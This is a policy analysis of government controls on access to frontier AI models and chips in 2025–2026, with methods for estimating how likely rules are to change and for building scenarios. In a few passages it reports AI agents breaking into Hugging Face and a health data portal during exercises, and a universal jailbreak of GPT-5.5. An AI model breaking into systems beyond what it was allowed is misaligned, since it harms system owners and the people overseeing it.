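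The US-China AI incident channel needs rules that neither country seems to have completed. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Reuters had reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. On 12 November the White House's Super Intelligence Force was still discussing national standards for reporting incidents, so the US had not yet met Triolo's first condition.

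The experts differ somewhat on what the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems. Deliberate attacks are harder to cover, because a government that launched one would be unlikely to report it.

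If the channel works, it could lead to new access rules. In June officials acted on a phone call from Amazon, and a warning from Beijing about an American model might have the same effect. US officials would trust a Chinese warning less, and might be unable to check it if China withheld the details. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives depends on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

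It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December there seemed to be no public report that the meeting had been held or postponed. The Taiwanese report also says the two sides had agreed to meet in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would miss the White House's deadline but still fall within the agreed period.

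Trump and Xi discussed AI in person on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against its safety risks and for AI that always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance. The conversation might count as the exchange promised for November, but neither side appears to have said so.

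Even regular dialogue between the United States and China may not produce shared rules on who can use a model. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which could bring their release rules closer together. But Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues persuasively that China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side has a lot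 to lose by accepting limits.

### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

All developers must document their models and follow a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule, so the European threshold covers more models.

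Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A case can start with, for example, an alert from a panel of independent scientists or a complaint from a company that builds on the model. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to fix the problem, and it can make those promises binding. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent.

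That is far longer than the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it got in June. But the exception for urgency could shorten that period, and US officials thought the Anthropic case was urgent. The developer would still know which article of the law the Commission was using, and it could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission's power covers only the European market. An American developer could comply by switching its model off only in Europe. For an open model, the Commission could stop only further downloads from the developer.

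European customers therefore have two governments to watch. A bank in Frankfurt that relies on an American model could lose access because of a decision in Washington or Brussels. The same finding could lead to both decisions, since evidence that someone can bypass a model's safeguards would interest the European Commission as well as the US Commerce Department.

The EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. A law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have started. Most will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Headlines about the delay could mislead readers, because it did not affect the Commission's power over general-purpose models, which began on schedule.

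US officials had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in a similar way, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The European delay was easier to foresee, because the Commission had published its proposal the previous November and the EU's legislators debated it in public. Companies could have judged a delay likely for months, but they could not count on the new dates until the law was final.

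### Allies after the June order

The June order applied to allies and rivals alike, so a British engineer lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same terms as a Chinese one. President Macron gave his G7 warning about the American "switch" in front of Trump while the models were still offline. France also has a commercial interest, because its company Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that reviewers consistently place near the frontier. The National Law Review, however, calls Mistral's flagship a strong open-weight model but not a frontier one.

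In Britain, lawyers and security executives discussed the practical consequences in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Fiona Phillips, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, said that export controls on goods such as chips usually set out restrictions in advance, so companies can write contracts accordingly. The June directive came with little notice. Mayur Upadhyaya of the software company APIContext said that a ban by nationality is hard to apply to development teams spread across several countries. Chris Newton-Smith of IO, a compliance company, said that few businesses had tested what would happen if they lost access to a model, because until then they had seen little reason to.

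The British government was meanwhile increasing its use of such models. Its National Cyber Security Centre launched Cyber Shield, a plan to use frontier AI in national defense, partly by having it attack and defend systems in exercises. SC Media UK does not name the models, but if Britain wants the strongest closed ones, they will almost certainly be American. An order like the one in June could then cut off the program's access to them, unless Britain negotiates an exemption.

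South Korea took a stricter line on independence. In January 2026 it reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national program to develop Korean models because Naver had relied on pretrained components that were not its own. It did so even though Naver is one of the country's strongest AI developers.

Singapore instead moved SEA-LION, its main national model, to a base from Alibaba's Qwen family in November 2025. Its developers gained a strong foundation without paying to train one, but future versions of SEA-LION will depend on what Alibaba chooses to publish. The United Arab Emirates also built its K2 Think model on Qwen.

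The EU began funding its "AI gigafactories", and India and Japan their national programs, before the June order was issued and Anthropic's models went offline, so the order cannot have prompted those decisions. Governments already wanted models of their own for reasons including language, industrial policy and earlier American limits on chips. Only new budgets or contracts, or a sharp change in existing ones, would show that the order had an effect.

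### Do cut-offs drive buyers away?

Many people reasonably expected the June order to push foreign customers towards domestic or Chinese models, but no public data seems to test this. The Chinese share of OpenRouter traffic in mid-2026 was measured at one time, so it does not show how much traffic moved because of the order. The National Law Review cites a US government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, but that growth began well over a year before the order, and low prices are a likelier cause.

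A better test would compare weekly use by country before 12 June, during the 18 days, and after Fable 5 returned. It would also separate customers who could use Fable 5 from those who had never paid for it. Only the model companies and the large cloud services have these figures, and they have commercial reasons to keep them private.

The June episode would be a weak test even with good data. Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 stayed online, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker American model the same day. Moving to Kimi or Qwen would have taken more work, and many companies would have needed legal advice first. The restrictions also ended before a large organization could have finished choosing a new supplier.

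The one documented switch followed a different US decision, the government's ban on Anthropic. During the ban, the Anthropic partner that worked for the Food and Drug Administration left the company. One American contractor for a federal agency is weak evidence of what a bank in Paris would do.

China also offers evidence about substitution, though only for chips. Beijing has answered repeated American restrictions by steering buyers towards domestic chips, but Bessent thinks the Chinese chip industry is probably many years behind. This suggests that a cut-off can lead a government to pay for substitutes, but that buyers are still worse off for years.

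The National Law Review argues the opposite view, that foreign buyers have no third option besides the United States and China. By one count, all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models (large models that others build on) come from those two countries, and nearly every national program still depends on Nvidia's chips and mostly on American partners. The article adds that a national model built on an American or Chinese model inherits its legal problems.

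This is right about the most advanced models and about chips, but too pessimistic about models that a country has already downloaded. If Washington or Beijing changed its rules tomorrow, Singapore could keep running its current copy of SEA-LION. It would lose access to later versions of the base model and perhaps to new chips, so its model would fall behind over months and years. That may be acceptable for translation or office work, but a security agency that needs the best available tool for finding software flaws would have a problem much sooner.

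Using Chinese models also does not fully protect a buyer from US restrictions. The sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups that the commerce ministry complained about could make it risky for a company that does business in the US to pay those developers for hosting or support. A copy of the model on the company's own servers would keep running, but the company's lawyers might still advise against using it.

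Companies that have built their software around one model therefore depend on it most in the short term. They can switch more easily when they sign their next contract, as governments can when they plan their next budget. If the June order drove buyers away, the effect would appear later and mostly in new business, such as a larger share of contracts for Mistral or more national projects built on Qwen. A second order would probably have a bigger effect, because buyers could no longer treat the June order as an exception. The effect would probably be larger still if the second order lasted for months or covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

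## How to estimate the chance that a rule will change

A buyer who fears another order like the one of June 2026 can roughly estimate the chance of one from past rule changes. US officials and courts have changed who may get advanced chips, model weights or frontier models about 20 times since January 2025. The estimate depends on how the analyst grades the evidence and counts the cases.

### Grading the evidence

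Most of what an analyst will meet falls into five grades: text in force, signed text that has not taken effect, official announcements, sourced press reports, and rumor.

The text in force is the best evidence of what a rule requires, but weaker evidence of what officials will do about it. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, stayed in the regulations unenforced for 18 months, and the GAO decision on it, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), did not change that. An analyst should therefore note separately what the text requires and whether officials enforce it. Official texts also contain errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) correctly dates the Affiliates Rule to 30 September 2025 in one paragraph but gives 20 September in another.

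A signed rule can still fail to take effect. Most duties in the AI Diffusion Rule had a four-month delay, and a new administration stopped them two days before they were due to begin. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect four days after its release, which left opponents almost no time to stop it.

Official announcements since January 2025 have usually been right about the direction of a change but unreliable about its date and legal form. BIS published its H200 rule within weeks of the president's announcement, but took 18 months to complete the "rescission" it had announced in May 2025. A remark by an unnamed official deserves less weight. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted a senior official on the reasons for the June order, but nobody had to stand by that explanation afterwards.

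A sourced report can be accurate about a plan that officials later drop. TechTarget reported in May 2025 that President Trump intended to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, citing Senator Ted Cruz, who said Trump had confirmed it. BIS announced the rescission within days. The reports about a draft chip rule in February 2026 seem to have been accurate too, but officials dropped the draft in March.

Rumor includes claims without a source and remarks that commit nobody to anything. Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, excluded such remarks in a question about relief from chip controls for China. Its rules, which Struct's *Will Trump announce AI export control relief* reproduces, exclude "suggestions, negotiations, expressions of openness". Trump's remark in November that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years would not count under these rules, even though the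 president made it.

### The changes since January 2025

The table includes voluntary measures and government requests as well as binding rules, because they also determined who could use a model. For example, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen GPT-5.6's first users. The only unfamiliar entry is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on chip factories that took effect the day it was published.

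| Date | Change | Covers | Direction | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Chips, weights | Tighter | Four months for most duties |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Extra checks by chip factories | Chips | Tighter | None |
| 9 Apr 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Chips | Tighter | None |
| 13 May 2025 | Promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Chips, weights | Looser | Two days before most duties |
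| Jul 2025 | Return of H20 sales to China | Chips | Looser | None |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Chips and other goods | Tighter | None |
| 10 Nov 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Chips and other goods | Looser | Nine days |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Chips | Looser | Several weeks |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Ban on Anthropic's models in federal agencies | Models | Tighter | Three days |
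| 26 Mar 2026 | Injunction against most of that ban | Models | Looser | Seven days |
| 2 Jun 2026 | Order creating the voluntary review | Models | Tighter | 12 days after a cancelled signing |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Export letter to Anthropic | Models | Tighter | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account |
| 26 Jun 2026 | Return of Mythos 5 for approved US organizations | Models | Looser | None |
| 26 Jun 2026 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request | Models | Tighter | None |
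| 30 Jun 2026 | Withdrawal of the letter to Anthropic | Models | Looser | None |
| 8 Jul 2026 | Clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Models | Looser | None |
| Jul 2026 | Presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates | Chips | Looser | Unclear |
| 1 Aug 2026 | Completion of the unpublished review framework | Models | Tighter | 60 days, but no text |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension | Chips and other goods | Looser | Four days |
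| 19 Nov 2026 | Remote-access rule and end of the weights control | Chips, weights | Tighter, but looser for weights | Four days |

If the remote-access rule counts as a tightening, there were ten changes in each direction. Seven of the tightenings were binding, and at least four of those came with no real notice, so the median notice was zero. Short notice does harm even when the direction of a change is expected. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips after the November rule. It also cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licenses.

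Another analyst could reasonably choose a different list. The table leaves out guidance that only confirmed an existing requirement and court rulings that changed no one's access. It also leaves out chipmaking equipment, such as the rule of 29 August 2025 under which Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix need individual licenses to ship equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

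More important, some changes never become public. Officials can tighten or loosen a rule through the licenses they grant, without changing its text, and the Commerce Department's licensing records are normally confidential. Outsiders learned how many chips it had approved for China only because Representative Brian Mast used a legal power to publish the figures. Any public count of rule changes is therefore probably too low.

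### From a count to a probability

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. To use one, the analyst counts past rule changes, divides by the length of the period, and assumes for now that changes occur independently at that constant rate.

Suppose a hypothetical rule changed three times in the past twelve months. If that rate continues, the expected number of changes in the next three months is 0.75. The chance of at least one change is lower than 75 percent, because some quarters will have more than one change and others none.

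The exact figure comes from the chance of no change at all. If the period *t* is cut into *n* short slices, the chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − (rate × *t* / *n*). Multiplying the *n* slices together gives a number that approaches exp(−rate × *t*) as the slices get shorter. Therefore:

P(at least one change within *t*) = 1 − exp(−rate × *t*)

At an average rate of three changes a year, the chance of at least one change within three months is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53 percent.

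The table shows that BIS published seven formal rules affecting advanced chips in the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026, so the formula gives a 60 percent chance of another within three months. But Biden's officials issued two of the seven in their last week. The other five, counted from Trump's inauguration, give 49 percent. Two of those five came out ten days apart in November 2026, and counting them as one brings the figure down to 41 percent. It is better to report a chance of around one half and explain the range, because a reader who sees only "60 percent" cannot see these two choices about what to count.

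The formula estimates only the chance of the kind of event the analyst counted. For example, a 50 percent chance that BIS will issue some new chip rule is little help in estimating whether a given data center in Malaysia will lose its supply.

### Why small samples mislead

Suppose the government has forced a developer to suspend one of its last ten frontier releases. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is real, but the figure of ten is assumed for illustration. Analysts would disagree about which releases to count.

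With one suspension in ten releases, the simplest estimate of the risk is 10 percent. A more careful analyst starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before looking at any cases. The average estimate is then (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 17 percent. The 95 percent interval, which on these assumptions has a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate, runs from roughly 2 to 41 percent. A 2 percent risk hardly justifies paying for a second supplier, while a 41 percent risk would justify considerable expense. Ten cases are too few to show which is closer to the true rate. With one suspension in 20 releases, the average would fall to 9 percent and the interval to between 1 and 24 percent.

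The table allows one count of this kind without an assumed denominator. Of the nine tightenings that are at least four months old, officials or a court stopped, suspended or mostly undid six within about four months: the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 requirement, the Affiliates Rule, the federal ban on Anthropic, the June letter and the limits on GPT-5.6. The same method gives an average of 64 percent and an interval from 35 to 88 percent. No loosening was clearly reversed as fast, partly because many loosenings were themselves the end of a tightening.

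An analyst estimating the chance that BIS will suspend or withdraw the remote-access rule by mid-March 2027 could start at 64 percent, but should then consider how closely the rule resembles the other six. A new president stopped one of them, and a court blocked another. The June letter cut off American customers, who complained loudly. The November rule mainly hurts foreign data centers and their Chinese clients, and members of Congress from both parties want tight chip controls. However, the Affiliates Rule also had a security purpose, and officials traded it away within six weeks. An estimate near one in three seems defensible, but it is a judgment, and whoever uses it should record which of these reasons moved it so that others can check them later.

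### Clusters, changed regimes and memorable cases

The formula assumes that changes come at a constant rate, but six of the 20 came between 2 June and 8 July 2026, when that rate would have produced about one. None came in the 100 days between 1 August and 9 November, when it would have produced about three.

Changes come in clusters because one dispute often produces several. The 20 entries come from only about 11 disputes. For example, the Affiliates Rule and Anthropic's June order account for three entries each. In a week when officials have just acted, another change to the same rule is much more likely than average, and in a quiet period it is less likely. An analyst can therefore estimate separately how likely a new dispute is to start and how long a current one will last.

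Counts of past rule changes also become less useful when the people or aims behind a policy change. Between October 2022 and January 2025, Washington mostly tightened chip controls on China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called the H20 decision of July 2025 an attempt to return to the time before October 2022. A base rate from the Biden years would have put the chance of that decision near zero. For models, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the events of June 2026 as a "sudden and significant policy shift" towards restriction. Counting from January 2025 gives too low a rate for orders on models, because officials were not trying to issue any for most of that time. Counting only from June 2026 bases the estimate on one dramatic month. It is worth calculating both rates, because the choice of period does not matter if they lead to the same decision.

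Counting from memory also distorts the estimate, because bans are easier to remember than cases where no ban followed. People who follow the subject remember the order against Fable 5, but few would list April 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and the US government issued no order. An estimate of how often a serious jailbreak leads to a ban should include both cases. The safest procedure is to set the criteria for the list first (for example, every universal jailbreak that a government institute has reported) and then look up what followed in each case.

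### What a news-based index can add

Economists measure uncertainty about policy by counting newspaper articles. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, 2016) introduced the best-known index. It searched ten large US newspapers for articles that contain "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". It divided the number of matches by each paper's total number of articles, so that the index would not rise just because a paper published more, and scaled the result to a long-run average of 100. The index rose around close presidential elections, wars and the debt-ceiling dispute of 2011. When it was high, companies that depend heavily on government spending tended to invest less.

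An index like this shows whether policy in general is unusually unsettled and allows comparison with earlier decades, but it is a poor guide to a single access rule. It would count an article about the June order only if the article also mentioned the economy and uncertainty, and it does not show whether a change would tighten or loosen a rule. It also mostly rises after an event has made the news. The H20 letter became public only through an investor filing, so newspapers could not have reported it beforehand. The 18 months of doubt about the AI Diffusion Rule worried exporters a great deal but probably produced few articles outside the trade press.

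The three economists' original index also had two parts that did not come from newspapers, which may be more useful here. One added up federal tax provisions due to expire, and the other measured how much professional forecasters disagreed. An analyst of access rules can list the dates on which suspensions, truces and transition periods end, and track how far apart the forecasts are.

### How forecasters have done

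Forecasting platforms collect many people's probability estimates. Their record on access rules is short, but it shows that the passage of time and the wording of questions often cause problems.

In *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether broad new US controls on chips, cloud access or weights would take effect between May and December 2025. On 9 May the crowd put the chance at 55 percent, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Four days later BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The crowd's forecast was 10 percent with three weeks left and 5 percent at the end, and the answer was no.

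A crowd's forecast can fall to near zero by the deadline even if the crowd has learned nothing from the news. If the chance of a change each week is constant, a 55 percent chance over the whole period shrinks to about 7 percent once only three weeks remain. The early forecast is a better test of whether the crowd understood the policy, and it was slightly worse than a coin toss.

The question also excluded controls aimed at a single country or company. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule inside the window, but it evidently did not count. The wording of a later question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*, could have caused more trouble. It covered controls that "explicitly target frontier AI model development" and took effect between November 2025 and July 2026. The June letter came within that period and concerned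 two frontier models, but it restricted their export and use, not their development. A forecaster who predicted the letter exactly could still have answered the question wrongly.

Metaculus, another platform, asked whether the United States would enact export controls for some generative AI software before 2026. Around January 2025, 74 forecasters put the chance at 75 percent, according to Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*. The forecast was still 65 percent months after BIS had published its control on model weights and promised not to enforce it. The weights control was on the books throughout, in a category for technology, not software. Much of the disagreement was probably about what "enact" and "software" meant.

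Forecasts that nothing would change within a short period did better. In will_aldred's (2024) *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of restrictions by the end of 2024 and were right, although a related rule on data centers abroad came almost two years later. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* drew 1,800 forecasters and also resolved no, in March 2026. The news items listed with that question included Jensen Huang's remark, seven months earlier, that selling Blackwell chips to China was a real possibility. The text of BIS's rule, which kept a presumption of denial for anything better than the H200, was a better guide than his remark.

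The most detailed record covers the 18 days of the June order. A Polymarket contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 41 cents implies a chance of about 41 percent.

- Around 14 June, traders gave Fable 5 a 56 percent chance of returning to US customers by 22 June and 76 percent by 1 July, according to Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). It returned on 1 July.
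- On 17 June, CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) showed a price of 29.5 percent for an end to the ban by 30 June, down from 48.5 percent. Fox Business reported the withdrawal at 8:31 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June, about three and a half hours before the deadline.
- On 24 June, the price was 41 cents for a return by 30 June and 65 cents for a return one day later, as Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) recorded. Nobody had a reason to think that 1 July was so special. The first contract had attracted about $40 of trading, and the second about $134,000.
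- On 1 July, the contract for a return by 3 July stood at 99 cents, up 75 cents in a day, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026). In between, Anthropic had announced that "we'll begin restoring access tomorrow", as The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reported.

Traders correctly judged from the first weekend that the ban would probably be short, but they could not predict when it would end. The day before Fable 5 came back, a newly opened contract still implied only about a 24 percent chance of a return within three days. Thin markets like these are useful for estimating roughly how long a ban will last, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to move a product to another model this week.

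FutureSearch's *Will Claude Fable 5's restoration to US-person access be DECOUPLED* (2026) tried to forecast how access would return. It gave a 40 percent chance that Americans would regain access before Anthropic met the government's demands for nearly jailbreak-proof safeguards and a full account of who had received the models. Its reasoning was good. It noted that the order did not restrict Americans and that Anthropic would soon be able to verify users, but that a company preparing to sell shares was unlikely to defy the White House. It considered a negotiated package or a long stalemate more likely than a separate return for Americans. The outcome was a negotiated package, but officials also dropped the demand for nearly jailbreak-proof safeguards, so either answer to the forecast question is arguable.

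Small play-money markets on Manifold gave sensible estimates that were hard to score. Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025) put the chance at 20 percent, and by then Nvidia was talking about licensed sales. In May 2026 another Manifold market gave a 75 percent chance of formal BIS action on AI chips by the end of September. The expected remote-access rule missed that date by seven weeks, so the outcome depends on whether lesser steps count, such as BIS's guidance of 31 May.

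Experts did not clearly forecast better than the crowds. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden told The Wire China in September 2025 that "export controls aren't in vogue" and that the administration would do little on them until it had settled trade. BIS proved the official wrong about three weeks later by issuing the Affiliates Rule, but the trade talks then ended the rule, so the official was right about the administration's priorities. After the H200 decision, one contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations warned that a shift in policy "could always lead to the reimposition of controls". No event could prove that warning wrong, so it can't help anyone choose between two plans. Nvidia was more candid about its own prospects. According to Fortune (2025), it left possible H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter because of "geopolitical issues",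 but told investors that they could reach $5 billion.

### Leading indicators, tested on past changes

A leading indicator is a visible event that tends to come before a change. An analyst can check the record of each of the usual indicators.

Lawyers watch the list of rules pending at OIRA, the White House review office, more than any other indicator. The draft chip rule listed there in February 2026 was a false alarm, since the rule that was eventually issued came nine months later. The date in BIS's regulatory agenda was closer, only 50 days too early. More seriously, the OIRA list can miss changes, because the office mainly reviews rules that officials classify as significant. BIS classed its extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension as "not significant", and letters to single companies do not appear on the public list. An empty list is therefore only weak evidence that no change is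 coming.

Expiring suspensions are more useful because they have dates. The only one to come due so far, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, was extended, as the politics suggested. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that after the United States and China extended the trade truce from their 2025 summit in Busan, BIS extended the suspension to the same end date, 10 January 2027. Anyone who knew the truce date could have predicted both the extension and its length. But Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS had published nothing by 28 October, so companies had no legal certainty until days before the deadline. BIS had also acted on the AI Diffusion Rule only two days before most of its duties began. When a rule has a date attached, the chance of a change is concentrated in the last days before it, so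 analysts can't estimate that chance well with a constant rate.

Summits have a mixed record as predictors of rule changes. The Busan meeting led to the Affiliates suspension within two weeks, and the H200 decision followed some weeks later. But the remote-access rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Summits seem to predict what happens to rules already part of the bargain, and to be much weaker evidence about other rules.

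A scheduled court hearing should change the estimate far more for a procurement ban than for an export letter. A hearing on the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic led to an injunction within weeks of the lawsuit. Court dates have not yet predicted any change to export rules. Legion dropped its case before any ruling, and the law shields most export decisions from ordinary review.

Bills and earlier rules can show what a rule change will cover long before it happens. In January 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* pointed to growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced computing. The same month, Mayer Brown (2026) noted that BIS's H200 rule drew attention to remote users in third countries. BIS restricted such access ten months later, though neither sign would have helped anyone predict the month.

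None of these indicators would have predicted the June letter, because it began with a private finding. To estimate the chance of such an order, an analyst has only the base rate, which has a wide uncertainty interval, and the general state of relations between the developer and the government.

Analysts can test the next dates in the same way. Shipments already on their way when the November rule took effect must arrive by 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). That date will probably pass without incident because few companies depend on it. The 10 January date matters more. If Washington and Beijing extend the truce again, BIS will very likely extend the suspension too, perhaps only in the final week. If they announce nothing, the Affiliates Rule returns automatically.

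## How to build and use a scenario that rests on an uncertain rule

If an analyst sees a one in three chance that officials will suspend the remote-access rule by March, a data center operator in Malaysia still has to plan for both outcomes. A scenario is a worked-out account of one possible future. The operator can use it to see how a decision would turn out in that future, and planners normally compare several scenarios.

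### What scenarios are for

Companies took up scenario planning largely because of Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that planning from forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that forecasting errors had since become larger and more frequent. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005) repeat his main complaint that forecasts tend to fail when a company needs them most.

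Access rules do not change on most days. On 11 June 2026, it would therefore have seemed safe to forecast that foreign customers would still have Fable 5 a week later, but that forecast would have been wrong.

The writer of a scenario claims only that if certain things happen, others will follow, whereas a forecaster claims that something will happen or gives its probability. Shell's planners had envisioned something like the oil crises of the 1970s, but they never saw prediction as the main purpose of their scenarios, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) reports that Wack thought scenarios help a company understand its risks and find options it had not noticed, and that he considered the second use more important in the long run. A firm that works out how it would survive without its usual AI model may discover, for example,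 that a cheaper one already handles half the work.

According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them. It helps to choose the decision before writing the scenario, and to leave out anything that could not affect that decision.

### Writing one, step by step

A hypothetical software firm in Dublin uses a single closed American model to answer its customers' questions. It wants to know whether to prepare for losing access to that model in 2027.

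The analyst starts by writing down the rule the scenario assumes, with its date and text. The entry might read: "In early December 2026 no published US rule requires a license for a customer in Ireland to query a closed model. Commerce withdrew its June order on two Anthropic models and reserved the right to reimpose it." If the text is secret, like that of the White House review framework, the analyst should record which leak the scenario relies on. Anyone who opens the file six months later can then check whether the assumption still holds.

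The analyst then lists who could change the rule and how fast. The Commerce Secretary could send a letter that binds the developer on receipt, and the developer could withdraw the model for its own reasons at any time. The European Commission could ask the developer to withdraw it, normally after giving it at least ten working days to respond. Congress would probably need months or years to pass a statute. The firm can start preparing for a statute when a bill begins to advance, but it has to prepare for a letter before one is sent.

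Three branches cover most of what could happen to the Dublin firm:

- Under open access, it uses the newest model as it does now.
- If only approved users get the newest model, the firm is probably not on the list and has to make do with an older one.
- In a cut-off, the developer disables the model on which the firm depends.

These branches describe what the firm can use, because the firm loses the same money whether the order came from Washington or Brussels.

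Each branch needs a probability and a duration. For 2027, the analyst might assign 75 percent to open access all year, 15 percent to a period when only approved users have access, and 10 percent to a cut-off. (These figures are invented, and the analyst would base real ones on past changes.) Classifying the year by its most severe restriction keeps the branches from overlapping. The duration should include a typical case and a bad one, because restrictions on models have varied widely in length. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days and the June order 18, but the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, in one legal form or another, is in its tenth month.

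Signposts are events, named in advance, that would change these figures. It is better to choose them before they happen, when nobody is yet tempted to explain them away. The Dublin firm could use these:

- A government institute reports a universal jailbreak of the firm's model. A cut-off becomes more likely, but only somewhat, since the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April led to no order.
- The developer starts checking customers' nationality. A future order could then cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected, so officials would hear fewer complaints at home. The analyst should lengthen the expected cut-off for a firm in Ireland.
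- Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. An order like the one in June would be easier to defend in court, and so might last longer.
- The White House publishes its framework. The analyst can replace guesses about which models it covers with the actual criteria.

The last step is to set a date for review. A firm that depends on chips could choose 10 January 2027, when the US-China truce ends. The Dublin firm could choose mid-February, when the Super Intelligence Force's report is due. It should hold the review even if nothing has happened, since several months without news are a reason to adjust the estimate. The German appliedAI Institute's white paper on AI progress over the next 36 months has a section on what should trigger an update and how often to make one.

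### Why a detailed story is less likely

Suppose the analyst writes a scenario in which researchers find a serious flaw in the firm's model, officials respond with a binding order, the order covers Ireland, and it lasts more than two weeks. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A reader who finds each step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely too.

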